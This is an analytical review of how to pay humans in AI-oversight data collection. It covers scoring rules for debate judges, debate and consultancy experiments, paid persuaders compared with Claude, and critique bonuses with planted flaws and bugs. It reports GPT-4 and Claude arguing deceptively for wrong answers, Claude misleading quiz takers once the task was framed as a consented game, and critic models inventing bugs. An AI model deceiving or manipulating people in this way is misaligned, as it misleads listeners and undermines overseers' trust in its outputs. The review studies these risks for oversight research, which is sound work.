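where $p$ is the probability on the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The logarithm is 0 if the judge was certain of the right answer, −1 if the judge gave it 50%, and −3.32 if the judge gave it only 10%. Scores are never positive, and the best are close to zero.

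Suppose a judge believes that answer A is right with probability $q$ but reports $p$. Leaving out the length penalty, the judge can expect to score

$$q\log_2 p+(1-q)\log_2(1-p).$$

A small increase in $p$ raises the first term in proportion to $q/p$ and lowers the second in proportion to $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The two effects cancel only when $p=q$, so judges do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

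A linear rule, which pays in proportion to the probability the judge gave to the right answer ($1 for 100%, 70 cents for 70% and so on), rewards exaggeration. A judge who is 70% sure can expect 58 cents for saying so (70 cents with probability 0.7 and 30 cents with probability 0.3), but 70 cents for claiming to be certain. The table compares the linear rule with the logarithmic rule and with a quadratic rule, $1-(1-p)^2$, which is also proper.

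| What a judge who is 70% sure reports | Expected score, logarithmic | Expected score, linear | Expected score, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | −0.88 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 90% | −1.10 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | Minus infinity | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The logarithmic rule has no lower limit, which makes it awkward to turn into money. The quadratic rule never falls below zero, so a project could pay out the score directly in dollars. But it gives judges only a weak incentive to be exact. The judge in the example loses only 4 cents by saying 90% instead of 70%.

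The proof assumes that judges want the highest expected score. But a leaderboard rewards rank, so a judge who wants to come first may exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a judge has one debate left, is 70% sure of the answer, and needs a score above −0.3 to overtake the leader. An honest report earns at most −0.51, so the judge can win only by exaggerating. Michael and colleagues ranked people by their averages over many debates, which makes such gambles less tempting than in a short contest.

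The judge also states a probability after each round, and the debaters can see it. Michael and colleagues argue that judges have no reason to misreport these probabilities either. That claim seems too strong, because only the final probability counts. A judge could pretend to favour one side to get better evidence out of the other.

### When another round is worth the cost

Given enough rounds, the debaters could quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer depend on their arguments. The penalty of 0.05 per round is there to prevent this. Michael and colleagues chose its size by considering a judge who is 90% confident. If that confidence is accurate, the judge can expect a score of

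$$0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1=-0.469$$

by stopping. At 92% the figure is −0.402. Moving from 90% to 92% therefore raises the expected score by about 0.067, which is more than the round costs.

This example makes continuing look better than it is. A judge who knew that the next round would raise their confidence to 92% should already be 92% confident. The next round might also lower their confidence. If the judge is equally likely to end up at 92% or 88%, the round improves the expected score by only 0.003, and the judge should stop.

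Another round is worthwhile when it could change the judge's mind. Suppose there is a one-in-nine chance that the next rebuttal will refute the argument the judge favours and lower their confidence to 50%, and that otherwise their confidence will rise to 95%. The expected gain in score is then about 0.10, twice the penalty for the extra round.

### What the debaters' rule rewards

Each debater scored $\log_2$ of the judge's final probability for their side. There was no length penalty, because a penalty would let a debater who expected to lose improve their score by losing sooner, perhaps by arguing badly on purpose. Debaters still had a reason to be concise, since the judge would allow only so many rounds.

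The rule also gives the two debaters a higher combined score when the judge is in doubt. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a finding of Michael and colleagues. If the judge ends at 50%, both debaters score −1, for a total of −2, which is the highest possible. If the judge gives the right answer 90%, they score −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47. A debater who defends right and wrong answers equally often would average −1 if judges always stayed at 50%, and −1.74 if they always ended up 90% sure of the truth.

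*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Michael and colleagues' rule is not zero-sum, but it probably did not lead to collusion. The debater with the right answer loses 0.85 points when the judge's confidence in that answer falls from 90% to 50%, and would want a favour in return in a later debate, but debaters did not learn who their opponent was until the debate was over. The leaderboards also ranked debaters against one another, so a general rise in scores would not have improved anyone's rank.

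A more realistic worry is that one debater creates confusion alone, since the debater who is behind gains more from confusing the judge than the opponent loses. If the judge gives a debater's side a 20% probability, and confusion raises it to 40%, that debater gains a full point while the opponent loses only 0.42 points.

Two simpler rules avoid this. A linear rule gives each debater the probability the judge assigns to their side, so the scores always add up to one. Win-or-lose scoring gives one point to the side the judge thinks more likely and nothing to the other. But these rules encourage different amounts of risk. Suppose a debater with a weak position can either defend it carefully, and end with the judge giving it a 20% probability, or tell a lie. The lie has a 30% chance of working, which would bring the judge's probability to 60%, and a 70% chance of being exposed, which would leave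 it at 5%.

| Rule | Score for a careful defence | Average score for the bold lie |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −2.32 | −3.25 |
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.215 |
| Win or lose | 0 | 0.30 |

Under win-or-lose scoring, a debater who is behind has nothing to lose by lying. The linear rule makes the choice between lying and not lying nearly even, while the logarithmic rule makes lying a bad bet, because falling from 20% to 5% loses the debater two points and rising to 60% gains only 1.58.

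A designer could keep that deterrent and remove the reward for doubt by giving each debater their own logarithmic score minus the opponent's. Both debaters then score 0 when the judge is at 50%, and 3.17 and −3.17 when the judge is at 90%. The bold lie still scores worse on average than the careful defence, at −2.80 against −2. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an equivalent reward for training models to debate, apart from the base of the logarithm. One drawback is that the leading debater's score more than doubles if the judge goes from 90% to 99%, so debaters who are already ahead may take foolish risks to turn a likely win into a near-certain one.

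### How the judges did

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, in which the expert had no opponent. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

The gap in accuracy is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or 5% after allowing for differences between judges. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began. By then the group of participants had changed, and they had much more practice judging debates than consultancies.

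Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, so the consultancy judges did worse than that on average, although they were right 74% of the time. The length penalty explains at most 0.2 of their score. Overconfidence explains much of the rest, since a judge who is right 74% of the time and always gives their chosen answer 74% would score −0.83 before the penalty.

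Debate judges were also overconfident when they reported at least 95% confidence, and were right only 88% of the time. Reporting 99% when the true chance of being right is 88% lowers a judge's score by an average of 0.28 points per debate, more than the penalty for five extra rounds.

Michael and colleagues examined the incorrect judgements, roughly 25 in each setting, and categorised them by cause. An incorrect judgement could have several causes, so the categories overlap.

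| Cause of error | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge stopped straight after changing their mind | 8% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Does not apply | 52% |

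In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, then, the judge stopped before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them. The scoring rule generally favoured continuing, since a round of human debate raised a judge's score by 0.09 points on average, almost twice the penalty for the round. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped because another round took time and effort, which the score did not take into account. Hourly pay covers the time, but it doesn't make a round less tedious, and a better score earned no extra money.

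Judges still spent four rounds on the average consultancy, even though each round was worth only about 0.01 points, a fifth of the penalty for it. So they were not simply trying to finish early. They seem to have been poor at telling when more argument would help. Michael and colleagues propose either requiring an extra round after the first round and after any change of mind, or increasing the reward for being right. The required round looks more reliable, because a bigger reward gives a judge who is confident but wrong little reason to continue.

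A debater rewarded only for persuading the judge may lie even when defending the right answer. At least one debater did so deliberately, thinking it would help. In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues had judges vote against anyone they caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters sometimes misread a story and judges could not always tell who had lied. Even without the rule, judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

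The advantage of debate also depended on how well the experts could deceive. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In consultancies, judges did better when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%), apparently because its lies were easy to detect.

### Evasive debaters at OpenAI

Participants in the story debates could settle many disputes by quoting the story. The OpenAI team that studied debate in 2019 wanted questions that depend on unfamiliar concepts, and took most of its questions from a book of physics puzzles. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

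The team first planned to show debates made up of short statements to large numbers of MTurk workers. This worried the team because the workers tried to finish tasks as fast as possible. But even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

Dishonest debaters had learned to evade questions by pretending not to understand them, calling them badly worded, or replying with questions of their own. They also did well by speaking first and framing the problem misleadingly, so that everything they said afterward could be true and still lead to the wrong answer.

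The team then changed the debate rules to stop evasion from working. Both debaters had to present their arguments at the same time, broken into smaller claims. Each then objected to particular claims, and the next round dealt with just one of those disputes. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest claim. The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a debater would lose if the judge found convincing evidence that they had lied.

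Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by saying that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater includes 5 in the lower range, and if the opponent challenges the second, the debater includes it in the upper range. An opponent can easily explain this trick, but it is much harder to explain in 250 characters that someone has used "the iceberg's displacement" in two different senses.

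The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier version of the opponent, who does not know which part of the argument has since come under attack. If the opponent always gives the same definition, one of their claims will be false under it, and if the definition changes, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. An AI system can be copied to allow this, but people cannot, so the team relied on good faith and went back to an earlier point in the debate when an answer seemed to have shifted. It also proposed teams of two, with one member out of the room, but had not tested this.

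A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning still had a reason to raise even a weak objection if it had more than a 10% chance of success. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so long or confusing that the opponent could not find the mistake, even knowing there was one. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments to be a serious problem in their debates, perhaps because an opponent who has the story can usually find a passage that contradicts a false claim.

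The OpenAI team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It gave up large statistical comparisons to revise the rules faster, and a small number of people played most of the debates. Its account is therefore good evidence that these tactics exist, but weak evidence of how often they succeed or how much each new rule helped.

### Writers paid by the vote

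Two earlier experiments used the same collection of story questions as Michael and colleagues, but paid writers for each judge they persuaded. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork for the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers to each question, without seeing the argument for the other answer.

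Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers were harder to defend. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story and brought writers' total pay to about $21 an hour.

The higher rate for wrong answers may have more than made up for the difficulty of arguing for them. Five judges read each argument in the rounds that determined the bonuses. If 70% of them chose correctly, an argument for the right answer would earn 35 cents on average and one for the wrong answer would earn 75 cents. Each extra vote for a wrong answer was worth five times as much as one for a right answer, so writers had a good reason to put most of their effort into misleading judges. A buyer that wants strong arguments on both sides might do better to set the rates so that an extra hour of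 effort earns about the same on either side.

In the main experiment, 194 MTurk workers acted as judges. They had 90 seconds with the story and earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. They rotated through three versions of the task, which showed the story alone, with quotes the writers had picked out, or with both quotes and arguments. On the roughly half of questions with the strongest evidence that the wrong answer was tempting, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with both, so adding arguments to the quotes did not help.

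Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer supported by a longer argument or more quotes. Each extra quote raised an answer's share of votes by about four percentage points when judges could see the arguments. Writers could therefore have earned a little more by padding, although Parrish and colleagues limited them to 500 characters and three quotes. In a survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had stopped trusting the arguments or had ignored them from the start.

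The second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals and again paid writers $18 per story. Writers earned a bonus of 20 cents for each judge who chose the answer they defended if it was right, and 75 cents if it was wrong. Writers defending a wrong answer also earned 75 cents for each judge who abstained. They therefore earned as much for confusing a judge as for persuading one, a stronger reward for creating doubt than in Michael and colleagues' rule.

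The writers did not obviously exploit this. In a sample the researchers rated, 85% of rebuttals for wrong answers and 90% of those for right answers clearly responded to the other side's argument. Rebuttals for wrong answers averaged 7.1 out of 10 for quality, and those for right answers averaged 7.9.

Paying judges for confidence that matched their accuracy had a clearer effect. Judges marked their answers on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant abstaining. Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses partway through because judges were overconfident.

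| Judge's report | First scale: right / wrong | Second scale: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $0.15 | $0.20 |
| Slightly confident | $0.30 / −$0.05 | $0.35 / −$0.17 |
| Moderately confident | $0.45 / −$0.30 | $0.40 / −$0.33 |
| Completely confident | $0.60 / −$0.60 | $0.45 / −$0.55 |

This is a proper scoring rule with only a few possible reports. Choosing an answer has a higher expected score than abstaining if the judge is more than about 57% sure under the first scale, or more than about 71% sure under the second. Among judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals, abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0% after the change, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, and right answers fell from 72.2% to 64.7%.

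The pay change may not explain all of the improvement. Several judges had said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick a side, so the researchers also told everyone that deciding when to abstain was part of the job and that no one would be dropped for abstaining often. A project that changes its pay scale should probably explain the change this way anyway.

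The arguments themselves still did not help the judges. Under the first scale, judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotes, slightly more often than when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. Under the second scale, judges were wrong about equally often with and without arguments.

Michael and colleagues think their debates worked better because judges could ask questions, debaters had to be ready for another rebuttal, and judges could not look at the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim it, so they needed the arguments less. The two studies also differ in that Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant, who tried to mislead the judge half the time. The 84% result therefore does not show that debate beats a good selection of quotes.

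### Human judges and AI debaters in 2026

Human judges look worse in five October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, which collected 507 human judgements. Ninety-two people each read one AI debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved from the right answer to the wrong one.

Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant. Sixteen of them moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, a bigger increase than among the debate judges. Training a model on these people's ratings would reward it for making people feel confident.

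Some judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Reading the debate raised their accuracy on the specific question from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still answered incorrectly.

Carro and colleagues' judges reached a final accuracy of 57.6%, far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues reported, but the two groups worked under different conditions. Michael's judges had practised for months, could question the debaters, relied on quotes that software had checked against the story, and got feedback after every debate. Carro's judges read three short rounds about subjects such as quantum computers and then answered. They were paid for their time, and the paper describes no bonus for accuracy or well-calibrated confidence. A scoring rule might have made them more careful, but nobody has run the same debates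 with and without one.

Pay also differed between the experiments, averaging £16.93 an hour for the debate judges and £11.48 for the consultancy judges, partly because the researchers revised their rates as they learned how long the tasks took. The difference could have affected how hard people tried, though it seems unlikely to explain why so many consultancy judges moved to the wrong answer.

Judges' confidence was still useful without a scoring rule. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in a group, 61.3% were right. Of those who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right, but they made up only 28% of the judges. A developer could use only these more confident judgements, but it would discard most of the judgements it paid for.

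Combining judges' votes helped more than having judges talk to one another. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into groups of three after the fact, and the majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. When people instead discussed the question with one another, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before to 62.2% after.

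If judges know that their votes are weighted by confidence, those who want their side to win have an incentive to claim to be 100% sure, and hourly pay does not discourage this. The judges in this study could not have inflated their confidence strategically, because the researchers formed the groups afterwards. A project that weighted votes openly would need a proper scoring rule, which penalizes inflated confidence when the judge is wrong.

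## Paying people to persuade without an opponent

A debater who lies can expect the opponent to object, but someone who persuades alone only has to convince the listener. If pay depends on what the listener ends up believing, the persuader earns as much for a false claim as for a true one, provided the listener is convinced.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific, a website for research participants. They made 354 persuaders and paired each with one quiz taker by live chat. Another 354 quiz takers chatted with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. The quiz had ten questions with two answers each. Some were general knowledge, some had an invented name as the wrong answer, and some were about events two weeks away.

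For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew which answer was right, except on the forecasting questions, where they saw only the recent trend. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most effective persuaders each got another £10, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. The accuracy bonus gave quiz takers with a partner a reason to resist bad advice.

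| Persuader and goal | Quiz takers followed the persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not apply | 70.2% |
| Person, right answer | 85% | 78.0% |
| Claude, right answer | 89% | 82.4% |
| Person, wrong answer | 35% | 62.4% |
| Claude, wrong answer | 46% | 55.1% |

The two columns don't match exactly because the researchers judged agreement on forecasts by the recent trend and accuracy by what later happened.

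Claude's lead was clearest when it was misleading people. When the researchers removed 12 questions that nearly everyone got right alone, its lead in arguing for right answers shrank to a difference that could easily be chance, but its lead in arguing for wrong ones remained. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek V3, beat the earlier human persuaders only at misleading, by 35% to 28% on the question types both had argued about.

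People arguing for wrong answers made things up. One told a quiz taker that Darwin sailed on the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. The persuader claimed to have read all of Darwin's correspondence with the captain, and the quiz taker replied "Ok".

### What the bonus can and cannot tell us

Every human persuader was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more persuasive. It does show that Claude beat people who had been offered this bonus, but there are reasons to think the bonus was a weak incentive.

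Only 14% of persuaders won the prize, which cost an average of £1.41 per persuader. The same money could have paid them about 24 pence for each success. Luck also mattered a great deal, because people followed 85% of advice towards right answers but only 35% of advice towards wrong ones. A persuader assigned seven right answers out of ten could expect seven successes, while one assigned three could expect five. Unless the ranking allowed for this, many persuaders lost much of their chance of a prize when the answers were assigned.

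The human persuaders also wrote little, averaging 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70, although they had at least two minutes. They sent an average of 2.1 messages per question, and the rules required two. They don't appear to have been trying hard to win £10, though short messages can be sensible in a chat. Their success rate stayed flat over the ten questions, so there is no sign that they learned from practice or gave up.

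*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used much stronger incentives. Its human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and some could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. One bonus formula multiplied £15 per conversation by the person's effectiveness relative to AI, so someone who moved listeners 60% as far as AI did would earn £9. Any improvement raised a person's bonus, even if they had no hope of coming first. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive across almost 19,000 conversations. This makes it much harder to blame poor motivation for the human results, but the groups differed in skill and preparation as well as pay, so the effect of the money itself is still unknown. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparisons between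 AI and human persuaders vary widely with the setting, which is a reason not to apply either result to every kind of persuasion.

*When Payment Undermines the Pitch*, by Barasch, Berman and Small, compared paid and unpaid advocates for charities and found that the paid ones seemed less sincere and were worse at getting people to donate. Advocates who earned nothing themselves, but were told that the donations they won would be matched, did as well as unpaid ones. For one of the studies, the researchers asked 36 people at a breast cancer fundraiser to record a video pitch, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Do-Gooders Makes Them Less Persuasive*. These advocates already cared about the cause, and pay may have weakened that motivation. This concern doesn't apply to someone assigned to claim that Darwin sailed on the *Terrier*, because they don't believe the claim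 in the first place. But a developer that wants heartfelt arguments for positions people hold should take the result seriously, and could try paying the bonus to a charity of the contributor's choice.

### Donations and campsite bargains

For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 conversations in which one MTurk worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. Persuaders could also donate some of their own pay. Wang and colleagues describe no bonus for persuaders who won a donation, although the dataset is sometimes taken for an example of pay by results.

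In the 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by strategy, persuaders relied most on the charity's credibility (779 sentences), followed by practical information about donating (362), logical arguments (325) and emotional appeals (237). Only practical information was significantly linked to donations, and that may be because people who had already decided to give asked how to do it.

Of the 236 listeners in these conversations who agreed to donate, 88 (37%) then gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. The instructions encouraged partners to keep talking until they agreed, so a listener could end the conversation by saying yes. Wang and colleagues could detect the broken promises because each person privately entered their actual donation afterwards. A buyer who paid persuaders for agreement in the chat would have paid for the 88 agreements that led to no donation. Persuaders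 could also promise to match a gift and then give nothing, but the analysis of broken promises covered only listeners.

Bargaining data are a clearer example of paying by results. In *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), pairs of MTurk workers played campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each worker received a random ranking of the three goods, which made a package worth 5, 4 or 3 points. Workers earned $2 plus a bonus of 8.33 cents per point, up to a maximum bonus of $3 for taking everything. If either person walked away, both got 5 points, worth 42 cents.

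This rule strongly favours agreement. Two packages of the least wanted kind are worth 6 points, so even that deal earns more than walking away. Only 36 of the 1,030 negotiations ended without a deal. Pairs that agreed weren't necessarily being lazy, because partners with different priorities can both do well by trading, and pairs did earn more in total when their priorities differed more. But Chawla and colleagues had to remove conversations in which people made little effort or discussed the task itself. They searched for words including "turns", "messages" and "10", which suggests that some pairs were working out how to reach the ten-message minimum.

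The researchers sorted what people said into nine strategies, from small talk and asking about the other person's preferences to playing down the partner's needs. Pairs tended to score fewer points together when they appealed to fairness or to the needs of others, such as children on the trip. These are only correlations, and people may complain about fairness because they are already getting a bad deal.

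None of the nine labels covers deception, although Chawla and colleagues name it as a risk for systems trained on negotiations. Their sample conversation contains a mild case. One player, whose lowest priority was water, had written beforehand, "We don't drink water that often." The player then told the partner that water was "a little important to us too" and asked for extra food in exchange for giving it up. The annotators labelled the message as coordination. The player finished with 22 points to the partner's 19, which was worth an extra 25 cents. The claim wasn't quite a lie, since each package of water was worth 3 points, but the pay rule rewarded the exaggeration, and a model trained on the conversation would learn to treat it as cooperative.

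### Paying for truth as well as persuasion

A buyer can make lying less profitable by adding a payment that depends on whether the listener ends up right. Suppose a listener starts 70% sure of the right answer. A contributor who can choose either side could raise that to 80% with an honest argument or lower it to 40% with a misleading one. The buyer pays $A$ dollars times the shift in belief towards the contributor's side, plus $B$ dollars times the listener's final probability for the right answer.

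With $A$ at $10, the honest argument earns $1 for persuasion and the misleading one earns $3. Adding $B$ changes the totals:

| $B$ | Honest argument | Misleading argument | No argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $0.00 |
| $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| $10 | $9.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| $15 | $13.00 | $9.00 | $10.50 |

Above $5, honesty pays better. In general, if an honest argument shifts belief by $t$ and a misleading one by $f$, the honest argument earns more when

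$$B>A\,\frac{f-t}{f+t}.$$

If $B$ is above $10, the writer earns less from the misleading argument than from saying nothing. The threshold is always $B=A$, because the writer then loses as much as they earn for each point of belief moved the wrong way.

If the buyer assigns sides, as Schoenegger and colleagues did, $B$ has to stay below $A$. Otherwise, a contributor assigned the wrong answer would earn more by arguing badly on purpose. With $B$ at $5, that contributor gains 5 cents for each percentage point of belief moved, while someone defending the right answer gains 15 cents.

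The scheme wastes money because, when $B$ is $5, the buyer pays $3.50 even if the writer offers no argument. Paying only $B$ times the change in the probability the listener assigns to the right answer would fix this without changing either threshold. With $B$ at $5, each argument would then earn $1.50.

In practice, $B$ would have to be higher. If the honest argument takes an extra dollar's worth of effort because the contributor has to check facts, the $5 threshold rises to $7.50. Mistakes in the answer key also weaken the incentive. If 15% of the buyer's answers are wrong, about the share that experts disputed in one audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the threshold rises from $5 to $7.14. Where nobody knows the right answer, the buyer can't pay $B$, except on forecasts, if the contributor is willing to wait until the outcome is known.

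The buyer also needs honest reports of what listeners believe. Listeners should give their probabilities privately, before and after the conversation, and a proper scoring rule should determine their pay. Otherwise, a polite listener could earn the persuader a bonus by pretending to be convinced.

### Should buyers pay for misleading arguments at all?

Developers need misleading arguments to test whether a judge resists them. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, which is the kind of weakness a developer needs to know about. Developers also need examples of manipulation to train programs that detect it. Schoenegger and colleagues' chats are well suited to this because the same persuaders argued for right and wrong answers, and the researchers recorded which was which. A detector trained on these chats couldn't rely only on recognizing who was writing.

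A model can learn to mislead from the same examples, particularly if someone trains it to imitate the arguments that worked. Training a model to persuade may have some of this effect even when nobody asks for lies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

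Misleading persuasion can also harm listeners. In the DeepSeek follow-up, misleading advice cut accuracy across the whole quiz from 75.3% to 57.8%. Some questions concerned personal finance and conspiracy theories, including a false claim that COVID vaccines affect fertility. The researchers told participants the right answers afterwards, as any buyer of such data should, but did not measure whether false beliefs lasted.

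Paying people to write lies is both less useful and less dangerous than it was a few years ago, because models now produce more convincing lies for almost nothing. Claude readily misled quiz takers once its instructions described the task as a game that everyone had consented to. A test made only from human persuaders' short messages would probably make judges look safer than they are. The responses of real listeners are harder to replace, since they show which falsehoods people believe and when they notice the deception. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to have models write most of the misleading arguments, spend the money on careful listeners, and keep the arguments out of any data that a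 model learns to imitate.

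## Paying people to write critiques

A buyer can at least test persuasive writing by asking listeners what they believe, but has less evidence for judging a critique. If a critic reports no flaws, the work may be good, or the critic may not have read it carefully. The buyer often can't tell which, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. A bonus for each flaw gives the critic a reason to look harder, but also to list trivial flaws and invent others.

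### When reporting a flaw pays

A buyer can discourage invented flaws by deducting money for false alarms. Suppose a critic earns $R$ dollars for each flaw that a validator confirms and loses $C$ dollars for each one the validator rejects. If the critic thinks a suspected flaw is real with probability $q$, reporting it earns $qR-(1-q)C$ on average, and staying silent earns nothing. Reporting therefore pays when

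$$q>\frac{C}{R+C}.$$

If a critic earns $5 for each real flaw and loses $1 for each false one, they should report anything that has more than a 17% chance of being a real flaw. If the reward and the penalty are equal, the threshold is 50%. Without a penalty it is zero, so the critic should report every suspicion.

The right threshold depends on what false alarms cost the buyer. If a real flaw is worth $5 to the buyer and dismissing a false one takes $1 worth of time, a 17% threshold suits both the buyer and the critic. A buyer who plans to train a model on the critiques may want a higher threshold, because the model could learn to invent flaws too.

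As with fooling bonuses, weak validation can make cheating profitable. Critics profit on average from inventing flaws whenever the chance that validators accept them is above $C/(R+C)$, the same threshold as before. With the $5 reward and $1 penalty, a critic earns an average of 20 cents per invented flaw if validators accept one in five. A buyer who encourages critics to report weak suspicions therefore needs better validators.

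The penalty doesn't discourage critics from reporting trivial flaws, because those flaws are real. One remedy is to pay more for more severe flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had critics at OpenAI grade each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the last. They didn't tie pay to these grades, but a buyer could pay $1, $2, $4 and $8 for them. With a $1 penalty, the confidence needed to report a flaw would fall from 50% for a minor flaw to 11% for a critical one, so critics would report critical flaws on much weaker evidence than minor ones. Someone other than the critic would have to assign the grades.

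All of this concerns flaws that the critic already suspects. It doesn't tell the buyer how carefully the critic searched.

### Planted flaws in summaries

A planted flaw is an error that someone inserts on purpose so the buyer can check whether a critic found it. Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to test whether critiques written by a model help people find mistakes. Contractors read a short story or an article, wrote questions about it, and answered each question with a summary of up to a paragraph. For some questions they also wrote a misleading answer. Its flaw had to be severe but slow to detect, such as a claim that contradicted an obscure part of the text, or the omission of an important but easily missed detail. The writer then recorded the critique that a successful critic should make.

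Other contractors criticised the answers. The researchers told them to write as many different critiques as they could think of, and to take enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They found only 27% of the planted flaws. Contractors who also saw up to eight critiques from a model found 45%. Because the flaws were planted, the researchers could measure how many the critics missed, which a count of critiques would not have shown.

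The model's suggestions did not make people noticeably less accurate. The writers of the misleading answers judged 73% of critiques valid when critics worked alone and 71% when critics had help. With help, the number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but across the whole experiment, most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws.

These figures depend on the writers' own judgement, because the writers decided whether other people had found their flaws. That was probably harmless here, since OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour and the paper describes no bonus. A project that paid writers for flaws nobody found would need someone else to decide whether a flaw had been found.

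Planted flaws can also help a buyer estimate how many natural flaws the critics missed. If critics find 27% of the planted flaws and 54 natural ones, the work probably contained about 200 natural flaws, provided the two kinds were equally hard to find.

### Bugs inserted into code

OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code, which gave the researchers a reference critique for every bug.

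To make the bugs hard to catch, contractors ran a critic model on the altered code and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers replaced this model twice during the project. They did not strictly enforce the rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find. The rule was still lenient, because a bug that the model catches 80% of the time has a 49% chance of being missed at least once in three attempts. Requiring at least two misses would cut that chance to 10%.

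The contractor who had inserted the bugs then compared their own description with three critiques written by models. Contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so in the final tests the researchers never let anyone rate their own work. Raters also agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of an inserted bug. A buyer who pays bonuses for good critiques needs this agreement, because otherwise a critic's pay depends on which validator reads the critique.

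Contractors who reviewed the code without help had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They still caught far fewer inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. But they invented fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than the models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough critiques than people working alone, and their rate of invented and trivial problems was between the rates for people working alone and the models.

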